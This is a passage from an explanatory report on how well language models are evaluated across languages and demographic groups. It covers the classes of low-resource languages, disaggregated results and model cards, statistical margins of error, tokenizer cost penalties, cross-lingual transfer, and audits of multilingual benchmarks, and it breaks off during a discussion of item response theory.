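# Deploying language models without evidence that they work across languages and demographic groups

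## What counts as evidence that a model works for a group of people

A large language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text to predict and produce language. It can answer questions, translate, summarise documents and write code, and chatbots run on such models. Deployment is the point at which a developer, or a company or public body that pays for access, makes the model available to users. Developers test their models before deployment, but mostly in English, and they mostly publish one average score. That score does not show whether someone who writes in Amharic, speaks a regional dialect or is seventy years old gets answers as good as everybody else's.

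Most of the testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some wider phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to solve school mathematics word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score measures reasoning only to the extent that the task is a good proxy for it, a property that psychologists call construct validity. The same concern applies to groups of people. A high score on word problems in English is decent evidence of how well a model solves them in English, but treating it as evidence about Somali needs separate support.

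Many people rely on these scores without being able to check them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) lists software developers who build products on someone else's model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who may want to seek a remedy when something goes wrong. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* cites official figures for language coverage, such as Meta's claim that its speech recognition handles 1,600 languages. It argues that this coverage has not led to reliability in local communities, where people report mistranslated farming and medical advice. Such reports establish that failures happen, but finding out how often requires measurement.

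### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much material exists for training and testing a model. A high-resource language, such as English, Spanish or Mandarin, has abundant digital text and many labelled datasets, which are collections of examples that people have marked with the correct answer. A low-resource language has little of either. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most widely used scale. The researchers counted labelled datasets in two large research catalogues, used the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text, and found that languages fell into six classes.

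| Class | Name | Example | Languages | Speakers | Data available in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo (Kenya) | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Almost none of any kind |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled data |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu | 19 | 300 million | A small set of labelled datasets |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion | Strong web presence, too little labelled data |
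| 4 | Underdogs | Russian | 18 | 1.6 billion | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 |
| 5 | Winners | English | 7 | 2.5 billion | Abundant text and labelled data |

A "low-resource" language can have many speakers. Amharic, with 22 million speakers by Joshi and colleagues' count, is in class 2, as is Swahili, with 18 million. They also compare Dutch, which had about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which had 18 million. Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the dataset catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two entries. Wealth is a large part of the reason for such gaps. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while the languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. *Mind the (Language) Gap*,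 a Stanford HAI white paper (2025), adds that the existing data for languages such as Swahili or Burmese is often poor and unrepresentative of how people use them. *BYOL* (2026), a proposal for adding languages to existing models, estimates that fewer than 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital presence to influence training meaningfully.

The scale's counts are six years old, and Wikipedia is a rough stand-in for everything people have written. Researchers also disagree about what "low-resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 research papers that use the term and found no shared definition: some papers meant a lack of labelled data, others a lack of speakers, software or trained researchers. Cherokee and Kalaallisut are both in class 1, but Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about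 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland. The classes therefore describe how much data a language has and give little information about the people who need it. They are still the common way to sort languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) uses them and treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, which covers 2.3 billion speakers on the 2020 figures.

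### Performance gaps and evidence gaps

People often confuse performance gaps with evidence gaps. A performance gap is a measured difference in how well a model works for two groups of users or in two languages. An evidence gap is a lack of any test that would show whether a performance gap exists.

If a developer has never tested a model in Zulu, a critic can't conclude from this that the model is bad at Zulu, nor can the developer conclude from a lack of complaints by Zulu speakers that it is fine. Scarce training data gives some reason to expect weaker results, and therefore to run the test, but that expectation can't replace the test's result.

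Evidence that a model works for a group matters even if the performance gap later turns out to be small, because people have to decide whether to use the model before they know. Suppose a clinic in Addis Ababa is considering a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Amharic. If the clinic deploys it untested, patients are relying on luck even if it works, and if the clinic holds back, they may lose something useful for no good reason. A test helps with either decision, even if it finds nothing wrong. It also provides a baseline for later versions. Developers replace their models often, and without an earlier Amharic score nobody can tell whether the new version is worse in Amharic than the old one.

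Other industries missed existing gaps in how well their products worked for different groups because they hadn't tested for them. Mitchell and colleagues recall that engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. Clinical trials that enrolled only men led doctors to overdose women. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require that trial results be broken down by groups such as age, race and gender.

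It is harder to decide how much evidence to demand before deployment. Uppadhyay and colleagues hold that supporting a language requires evidence that the system works in ways that are meaningful to its users, in their own linguistic and cultural setting. That is a high standard, and testing takes money and time, while people go without the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The experts were writing about the risks of the most capable systems, but the clinic faces a similar choice.

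### How a weak result disappears into an average

Take an invented model that a developer has tested in 42 languages. It scores 96% in 36 of them and 82% in the remaining six. The average is

(36 × 96 + 6 × 82) / 42 = 94%.

The model gives speakers of six languages a wrong answer 18% of the time and everybody else 4% of the time, but a reader who sees only "94% across 42 languages" will suppose that it does about equally well everywhere. The six languages make up only a seventh of the list, so their average score has to fall by seven points to lower the overall average by one.

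Weighting the average by users instead of languages makes it more misleading. If speakers of the six languages are 2% of the model's users, the average rises to 95.7% even though the model works no better for anyone.

Real results can be more uneven than the invented ones. On *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense that more than 350 researchers wrote for over 100 languages, some commercial models average above 90% across languages. But on the part of the test that uses the same questions in every language, the best commercial model still scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best.

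The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each language or group. Mitchell and colleagues gave the practice its standard form in machine learning. They proposed that every released model carry a "model card", a one- or two-page document stating what the model is for, how its developers tested it, and how it performed for each relevant group, with confidence intervals where possible. The proposal followed failures in face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Such problems had come to light only after companies deployed the systems and the people they failed spoke up.

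One of the sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs, and it reports two problems that a single accuracy figure would not have shown. Among the faces the program labelled as smiling, the share of mistakes was much higher for older men than for other groups. The program also tended to miss the smiles of men as a whole.

A model card depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, as its inventors admit. The format also predates general-purpose chatbots. *EvalCards* (2025) criticises the original guidance for centring on older kinds of model and lacking a dedicated structure for reporting safety tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that links reported results to records of the test runs that produced them. Both build on the older idea that developers should publish their results in a form outsiders can compare.

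### How many questions a claim needs

Splitting a score by group has a price, because each group's score then rests on fewer questions. The standard way to express the resulting uncertainty is a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions the test might have contained. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error is

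1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score on one draw and the score on the whole pool. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin wide enough that, over many repeated draws, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. If a model scores 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04 and the margin is about 8 points, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 1,600 questions, 16 times as many, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

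A performance gap is a difference between two scores, and both are uncertain. To get the standard error of the difference, Miller squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. If both groups score around 80%, that gives:

| Questions per group | Margin for one group's score | Margin for the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
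| 1,600 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

With 100 questions in each of two languages, a real gap of five points would be hard to tell from chance. The culturally specific part of *Global PIQA* has exactly 100 questions per language, which is enough to detect a very large drop in accuracy in one language but too few to rank languages a few points apart.

Asking the same questions in both languages reduces the margin of error. Some questions are hard in any language, and comparing the answers question by question removes part of the variation this causes. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 11-point margin falls to about 8.

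Translating a test also makes its overall average less certain than the number of items suggests, because versions of the same question in different languages are not independent. Miller's example is MGSM, a mathematics test whose 2,500 items are 250 problems, each in several languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points on real model results, and allowing for the repetition raised it to 1.62.

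The basic formula gives margins of error that are too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations in which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which are no harder to compute. The choice of method matters less than the fact that most researchers don't report uncertainty at all. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Margins of error also don't account for a badly chosen set of questions, because they measure only chance variation in which questions were sampled and assume that the sample came from a suitable source.

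The formula breaks down when a model makes no mistakes. With p = 1 the margin is zero, as though 100 correct answers proved that the model could never fail. Safety claims often rest on this kind of result, where testers tried a number of dangerous requests and nothing went wrong. Medicine has a simple rule for such cases. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is roughly 3/n. Hence no failures in n trials is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged the rule on surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, and gave it for n above 30. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) noted that after no adverse events in one group of patients, three in the next group of the same size would be quite possible.

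If the clinic in Addis Ababa ran 100 test conversations without a dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be 3%. To claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, the clinic would need 3,000 conversations without one, all in Amharic, since conversations in English would not count.

### Groups within groups

People belong to several groups at once, which multiplies the number of combinations to test. Splitting 42 languages by two sexes and four age bands gives 336 combinations. Testing each with 100 questions takes 33,600 questions and gives a margin of error of 8 points per combination. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take 537,600 questions. Adding a standard and a regional dialect for each language doubles both totals. With a fixed budget of 1,600 questions in one language, each of the eight combinations of sex and age gets 200 questions and a margin of 5.5 points. Even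 if the model treated all 336 combinations identically, about 17 would fall outside their 95% margins by chance, so some groups could wrongly appear to be worse served than others.

Testing each trait separately and assuming that the effects add up can miss problems that affect people with a particular combination of traits. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, and rejected the claim that it discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so checking sex and race separately had revealed no discrimination. No developer can test every combination, so somebody has to choose which ones matter for a given use, and Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to explain that choice on the model card.

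### The kinds of evidence

Audits of benchmarks and release documents, such as Uppadhyay and colleagues' review of 51 multilingual benchmarks, can show that evidence is missing, but not how well the model would have performed. To measure the performance gap, researchers run the same test in many languages, though the result covers only the tasks in that test.

Sex and age need another approach, because a mathematics problem reads the same whoever asks it. Researchers write matched prompts that are identical except for one cue about the user, such as a name or a stated age. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from the cue, though a single cue represents a real person poorly. On questions with no correct answer, such as moral or political ones, surveys of different groups can show whose views a model's answers resemble, and ratings by people from those groups can show who likes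 the answers.

Audits of chatbots in public use examine the finished product, including any search tools and filters the company has added, as it was on the days of the audit. Field trials come closest to measuring what the clinic wants to know. Researchers give the tool to some people and not to others, and measure whether the first group ends up better off. These trials are slow and expensive, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results are out.

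## Why results in English may not carry over to other languages

How well a model that works in English will work in another language depends on how much text in that language it learned from and how its software splits the text into pieces. It also depends on how much skills learned in one language help in another, and on which languages the developer used when training the model to be helpful and safe.

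### The text a model learns from

A model learns a language mostly from text collected from the web. Companies seldom disclose what is in their collections, but some researchers publish theirs. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection that covers close to 200 languages and holds about 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. English accounts for 55% of it.

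| Language | Tokens | Share of the whole | English tokens for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | 55% | 1 |
| Spanish | 658 billion | 2.2% | 24 |
| French | 584 billion | 1.9% | 27 |
| Czech | 126 billion | 0.4% | 130 |
| Ukrainian | 81 billion | 0.3% | 200 |
| Catalan | 22 billion | 0.08% | 730 |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Basque still has a lot of text compared with most languages. It has 1.6 million documents in *FineWeb2* (2025), a similar collection that leaves out English. Only 203 of the collection's 1,868 combinations of language and script have at least 10,000 documents.

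The text available for small languages also comes from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of the combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2*, more than half the documents come from Wikipedia or from websites connected with the Bible. A model trained on such a collection gets hardly any of the language a patient would use to describe a rash.

Some of the text collected for small languages is in the wrong language. Programs sort web pages by language automatically, and even a small error rate can fill a small language's collection with pages from a more common relative. Suppose the web holds a million pages in a large language and 1,000 in a small, closely related one. If the program recognises every page in the small language but also mistakes 1% of the other million for it, the small language's collection will contain 1,000 right pages and 10,000 wrong ones, so 91% of it will be wrong.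 *FineWeb2* reports that text from a larger relative sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's data, and describes an extra filter added to remove it. Oepen and colleagues used native speakers' checks of samples from HPLT 3.0 to estimate that 66% to 75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, compared with at most 1% of the English ones. This may do little harm because Bosnian and Serbian are so close, but confusing less similar languages would do more.

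The sorting programs are also less accurate than published results suggest. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked native speakers to label web text in 109 languages and ran eight popular programs on it. They concluded that existing tests, many of which use clean, professionally translated sentences, overestimate accuracy on web pages for many languages. Their own test probably still overestimates accuracy, because they used such programs to find the pages.

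These are good reasons to expect models to be weaker in languages with little text, especially in everyday speech. But developers can change the proportions of languages in the training text by licensing more text, translating it or repeating what they have. Doing so doesn't necessarily worsen results in English. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), giving smaller languages a larger share of the training text improved a model's results in English.

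### How a tokenizer cuts text into pieces

Before a language model processes a message, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding or a similar method. The procedure starts with a large sample of text, split into single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a set size, about 200,000 pieces for o200k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.

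Only frequent strings get their own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so a common English word becomes a single token, while a word from a language that was rare in the sample stays split into several. Many scripts also need more bytes per character than English. A plain English letter takes up one byte and a Khmer or Amharic character takes up three, so a Khmer word with no merged pieces takes three tokens per character.

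Script isn't the whole cause, though. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 snippets of help for beginner programmers into five languages. On o200k, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English. Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many, even though it uses Latin letters, to which it adds marks for tone. (The Yoruba was machine translation, so its figure is rough.)

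Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, tested the role of frequency directly by training tokenizers that differed only in how much French their sample contained. With no French in the sample, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as the same text in English. When a quarter of the sample was French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share to three quarters reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A modest share of a language in the sample is enough to remove most of the penalty, at least when the tokenizer covers only two languages.

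Serval also measured tokenizers in current use, on news sentences that professional translators had put into 124 languages and varieties. The median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. What this means for a user is a matter of arithmetic. Take a message that is 500 tokens long in English. GPT-4o's price for input was $2.50 per million tokens in May 2026, according to Roy and colleagues, and its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 128,000 tokens. Assume that the model writes 100 tokens a second. Serval's ratios for o200k then give:

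| Language | Ratio to English | Tokens | Price of a million such messages | Time to write a reply of that length | Messages that fit in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 500 | $1,250 | 5 seconds | 256 |
| French | 1.36 | 680 | $1,700 | 7 seconds | 188 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 805 | $2,010 | 8 seconds | 159 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 1,040 | $2,600 | 10 seconds | 123 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 1,620 | $4,050 | 16 seconds | 79 |

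The prices and the window follow directly from the token counts. The times are less certain, because real systems have other sources of delay and Serval declined to infer any speed effect from token counts.

The penalty also varies widely between tokenizers. Khmer's ratio is 2.43 on Google's Gemma 3 and 14.32 on Mistral's Tekken. Figures in *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) imply that the same Amharic text takes about three times as many tokens on o200k as on Google's Gemma 4, so the clinic in Addis Ababa would be billed for many more tokens on o200k.

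Long conversations can widen the price difference between languages, because many applications resend the whole history with every new message. Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once the input passes 200,000 tokens. In a simulation by Serval, a conversation in French reached that threshold at turn 29 and the same conversation in English at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

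It is less clear that fragmented text also leads to worse answers. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy in 16 African languages tended to be lower where the tokenizer produced more tokens per word, by up to 18.5 points for each extra token, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Somide found no link in GPT-4o's scores for 15 African languages. Amharic had by far the most fragmented text and averaged 59%, while Wolof, with much less fragmentation, averaged 37%. The evidence is too weak to support Somide's conclusion that developers can choose a cheaper tokenizer without giving up quality. With 15 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. Developers also can't simply swap the tokenizer of a finished model, so choosing another tokenizer usually means choosing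 another model.

A deeper problem with both comparisons is that languages with badly fitting tokenizers often have little training text as well. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, separated the two by training otherwise identical models with 54 tokenizers and measuring how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer measurably affected predictions in every language, and the effect was larger in languages with less training text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample always made the model worse at predicting it. But giving smaller languages a larger share of the sample also made the model worse at predicting them, especially when the model's training text contained repeats. A tokenizer that gives more of its vocabulary to a small language may therefore save its speakers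 money without giving them a better model. The models were small, with 1.27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and how well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to how well it answers questions.

### What carries over from English

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for every language. A model that has learned from English text how to compare two doses of a medicine does not have to learn this again from Amharic text, as long as an Amharic sentence produces much the same internal state as an English sentence with the same meaning. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

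There is some evidence of such sharing inside models. In *Competence Collapse in Code-Mixed Generation*, Yadav (2026) compared nine models' answers in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and found that the Hinglish answers were about 11% lower in quality. Yadav then added a computed correction to the internal activations of six models, without retraining them. This recovered some of the quality while keeping the answers in Hinglish, which suggests that the models already had the ability but did not fully use it when prompted in Hinglish.

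A stronger claim, which Zhang and colleagues argued for GPT-3.5, is that models work in English internally and translate the result. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, object that the argument relied heavily on test material that GPT-3.5 had itself generated. If the claim were true, one would expect models to do best in English and next best in languages that resemble it. Moskvina and colleagues gave three models short puzzles about who did what to whom, in 12 languages. None of the models did best in English. GPT-4o answered 94% correctly in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 82% in English, and similarity to Spanish predicted accuracy better than similarity to English did. This was one narrow task with models that are no longer current, but it shows that models can score higher in other languages than in English.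 Models can also transfer what they learn from languages other than English. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, small models that had both English and Russian as their main languages predicted most other languages better than models with only one of the two.

What a model learns from one language helps least with the grammar of another, since every language has its own grammar. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained a separate tiny model on each of 350 languages. On a grammar test, these models averaged 78.8%, slightly more than multilingual models about eight times their size. On reasoning tests, every model scored close to chance, so the experiment couldn't show whether reasoning carries over better. The researchers suspect it does, because patterns of reasoning depend less on the language.

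A model's training in a widely used language can even interfere with its use of a smaller, related one. Das (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Interference*, tested models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 on Kamtapuri, a language of North Bengal that shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Bengali. The models did well on comprehension, with up to 88% accuracy in translation. But when writing Kamtapuri, they never produced its distinctive word forms, although they got more than 96% right on a comparable test in standard Bengali. Adding five examples to the prompt raised their accuracy from zero to only 10%, and they often replaced Kamtapuri words with Bengali ones. A developer who had tested only comprehension would have wrongly concluded that the models could handle Kamtapuri.

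Such failures can sometimes be reduced by changing the prompt. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) worked on Tulu, a southern Indian language with over two million speakers and very little text online. They added a description of Tulu grammar to the prompt and told the model not to use words from related languages. Vocabulary from those languages fell from 80% to 5%, and native speakers helped validate the results.

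Informal writing is another weak point. Ravikiran, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tokenizers Fail on Informal Hindi Expressions?*, found that tokenizers kept almost no informal phrases intact when the Hindi was written in Latin letters instead of its own script. Testing only in formal Hindi would not reveal this problem.

Facts carry over between languages only if they appear in the training text. English sources cover paracetamol well, so a model may be able to answer questions about it in Amharic, but transfer can't supply a local brand name that appears nowhere in the text. Machine-translating English text doesn't solve this, and Stanford HAI warns that the result may lack linguistic precision and cultural understanding. Developers can instead have the system look up local documents before it answers. Adebesin and Tairu (2026) tried this with 460 questions about 92 drugs in *Evaluating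 Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medication Question Answering on Nigerian Drug Labels in Yorùbá*. The reliability of the answers depended on the search method, so such a system needs its own test in Yoruba.

### Training on examples and ratings

A model trained only on raw text can continue a document but may not answer questions helpfully, so developers train it further. People write good answers for it to imitate, and others choose the better answer from each of many pairs. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and use its scores to adjust the main model. Developers also add safety examples, which pair dangerous requests with suitable refusals.

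Collecting ratings and safety examples in a language takes fluent speakers, sometimes with medical or legal training, and someone who can check their work. Adding a language costs about the same whether it has one million speakers or 500 million, so companies have a reason to concentrate on a few large markets. Developers rarely publish how many of their ratings and safety examples are in each language, so the imbalance at this stage is inferred from costs more than measured.

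The public evidence is consistent with this inference. Bengali has about 240 million native speakers, yet *BanglaLlama* (Zehady, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) relied on translations for the 224,000 examples used to teach a model to follow instructions in Bengali. *Apertus* (2025), an open model whose training text includes a collection in 1,811 languages, shows a similar imbalance at an earlier stage. Its developers filtered web text for quality and toxicity in only the 20 best-resourced languages, because the amount of text drops off quickly after those.

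Because of this imbalance, a model's manners and caution will probably be less dependable in languages with few examples, and only direct tests can show whether its safeguards work there. It is hard to show that the later training caused a particular failure. Das attributes the Kamtapuri result to this training, and describes the problem as a bias towards dominant languages rather than a lack of knowledge. But the study did not compare the same model before and after the later training, and the far larger amount of Bengali in the raw text could have had the same effect.

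Models that grade other models' answers may relieve the shortage of human raters. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, found 96% agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and people on whether Romanian answers were faithful to their source documents. But Romanian has far more text than most languages, and someone has to check a grader in each new language before relying on it.

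### Why an old weakness may be gone

Much of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones will probably do better. Tokenizers have improved. Llama 4 has a larger vocabulary than Llama 3.1, and Meta trained it on far more multilingual text. By Somide's count, Amharic and Tigrinya needed an average of 9.3 times as many tokens per word as English in Llama 3.1, and 3.2 times as many in Llama 4. Newer training methods may also help. In *The Token Tax*, two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 15 and 23 points lower in African languages than in English, while the other models scored 25 to 40 points lower.

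Larger models also have more capacity to hold many languages and to share skills between them. On the grammar test that Chang and colleagues used, Google's Gemma 3 scored 72% with 270 million parameters and 78% with a billion. But an older multilingual model, XGLM, scored lower at three times the size, so larger models aren't always better. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may well not share their weaknesses.

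Some gaps between languages may be artefacts of the test. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, with tokenizers that compressed the two languages equally well. On multiple-choice science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. When the two models wrote out their answers instead, both scored about 33%. The multiple-choice scores had depended on how closely the wording of the options matched the wording in each model's training text. When the researchers scored each option by its most favourable paraphrase, the gaps fell below one point. This is good evidence that Spanish is no harder for a model than English when the training material is equal. Few languages will get equal material, though. The Spanish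 models were trained on a translation of 120 billion tokens of text, and Spanish is close enough to English for machines to translate well.

For the clinic in Addis Ababa, some of these mechanisms are concerning and others are reassuring. Amharic has little training text and probably few human ratings, but the newest tokenizers handle it far better than the old ones did, and much medical knowledge could carry over from English. Nobody can calculate an accuracy figure from these mechanisms, and the example of Wolof and Amharic shows how wrong a guess from token counts alone would be. The mechanisms do give the clinic a reason to test the model it would use, and they suggest including questions in patients' everyday Amharic, local drug names, and answers that the model has to write in full.

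## Audits of the tests: which languages are covered, and how well

The clinic in Addis Ababa would probably look for a published test in Amharic before paying for its own. In October 2026 Uppadhyay and colleagues surveyed the tests available in 51 multilingual benchmarks. Because many benchmarks bundle older datasets, they split the 51 into 242 separate datasets and counted each only once. They used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to extract the details of each dataset from the published papers, and corrected its entries by hand. Together the datasets cover 219 languages.

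The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft Research India, found the 51 benchmarks through the literature, leaderboards and online repositories rather than by random sampling. About 15 of the benchmarks are devoted to Indian languages. A different selection would give somewhat different percentages, especially for South Asia.

### Many languages, few tests for each

Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 of the datasets, while 36% of the languages appear in only one. Nobody can check a surprising result in those languages against a second test. The collection includes 62 languages from Sub-Saharan Africa and 45 from Europe, but only two from Oceania, where people speak more than 1,400 languages.

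Low-resource languages are tested on few kinds of task, although 65% of the languages covered belong to the two lowest classes on Joshi and colleagues' scale. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the tests into 15 kinds of task, such as translation, mathematics, coding and safety. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three. In class 0, more than half of the testing consists of translation and simple classification, such as deciding whether a comment is positive or negative. A model can do well on both and still make mistakes in other tasks, such as telling a patient what dose to take.

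Safety tests are the rarest kind. They make up 7% of the testing in the best-resourced languages and about 1% in class 0, or about two of the 178 combinations of a dataset and a language that the researchers found there. *AfriGuard* (2026), a new safety test in ten African languages, is not part of the audit and fills a little of this gap.

An earlier and much larger review, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), found similar limits on what the tests cover. Two thirds of the tasks required a model to choose or classify, and under a quarter required it to write, which is mostly what chatbots do. Much of the text came from news and social media, while health care and law, which people often consult chatbots about, were underrepresented.

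### What translation does to a test

Developers of multilingual tests can translate an existing test, usually from English, or have speakers of the language write a new one, called a natively authored test. Of the combinations of dataset and language that Uppadhyay and colleagues counted, 56% were translations from English, 36% were natively authored and 8% were partly adapted. The share of translations is lower when counting datasets, at 35%, because translated datasets tend to cover more languages. For example, an English test translated into 40 languages counts as one dataset but adds 40 combinations. The natively authored share is smallest for the languages with the least data, at about 20%, compared with about 40% for the best-resourced languages.

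A translator who follows the English closely may produce text that is grammatical but that no native speaker would write, which linguists call translationese. A model's score then partly reflects how well it reads translationese rather than the language patients actually write.

Even a perfectly translated test can contain questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, examined this problem in MMLU, a widely used exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Their 200 reviewers read 2,850 of the English questions and marked 28% as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among the questions tied to a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe, and among those tied to Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States.

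One question, for example, asks when a sale under the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American commercial law, carries an implied warranty that the goods are fit for a particular purpose. Even when translated flawlessly into Amharic, the question tests American law, so a correct answer does not show that the model knows the rules that apply to a shopkeeper in Addis Ababa.

Reviewers marked 68% of the humanities questions but only about 5% of the medical ones (19 of 350). Translation is therefore a more reasonable starting point for a clinical exam than for a history exam, though a translated clinical exam would still lack local drug names.

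The 14 models that Singh and colleagues tested scored higher on average on culturally specific questions than on culturally neutral ones, probably because most of the culturally specific questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models are stronger. In a smaller version of the test with equal numbers of both kinds, the culturally specific questions were harder. Compared with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, the models' ranking changed by an average total of 7.3 positions per language on the culturally specific questions and 3.7 on the neutral ones. Part of this difference arises because neutral questions make up 72% of the full set and so have more influence on the overall ranking.

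Translation quality is a separate concern. Singh and colleagues used Google Translate and had people check part of the output, and the checkers changed 36.9% of what they reviewed. Amharic was one of 11 languages that relied on volunteers, who edited an average of 362 questions per language, so most of the 14,000 Amharic questions are unrevised machine translation.

Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored clearly higher on Yoruba questions translated by machine than on those translated by people. In French, models generally did better on the human translations. The researchers suspect that much of the Yoruba text that models learn from is itself machine-translated, so the machine-translated test resembles the training text. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, machine-translated tests overstate models' abilities most in the languages where the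 models are weakest.

### Whether a translated question is still the same question

People who compare scores across languages assume that a question is about as hard in Swahili as in English, after allowing for models being weaker in Swahili overall. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 models the mathematics test MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models a 400-question version of Global MMLU in seven.

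Their method comes from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If translation makes the question one unit harder, the chance falls to 27%.

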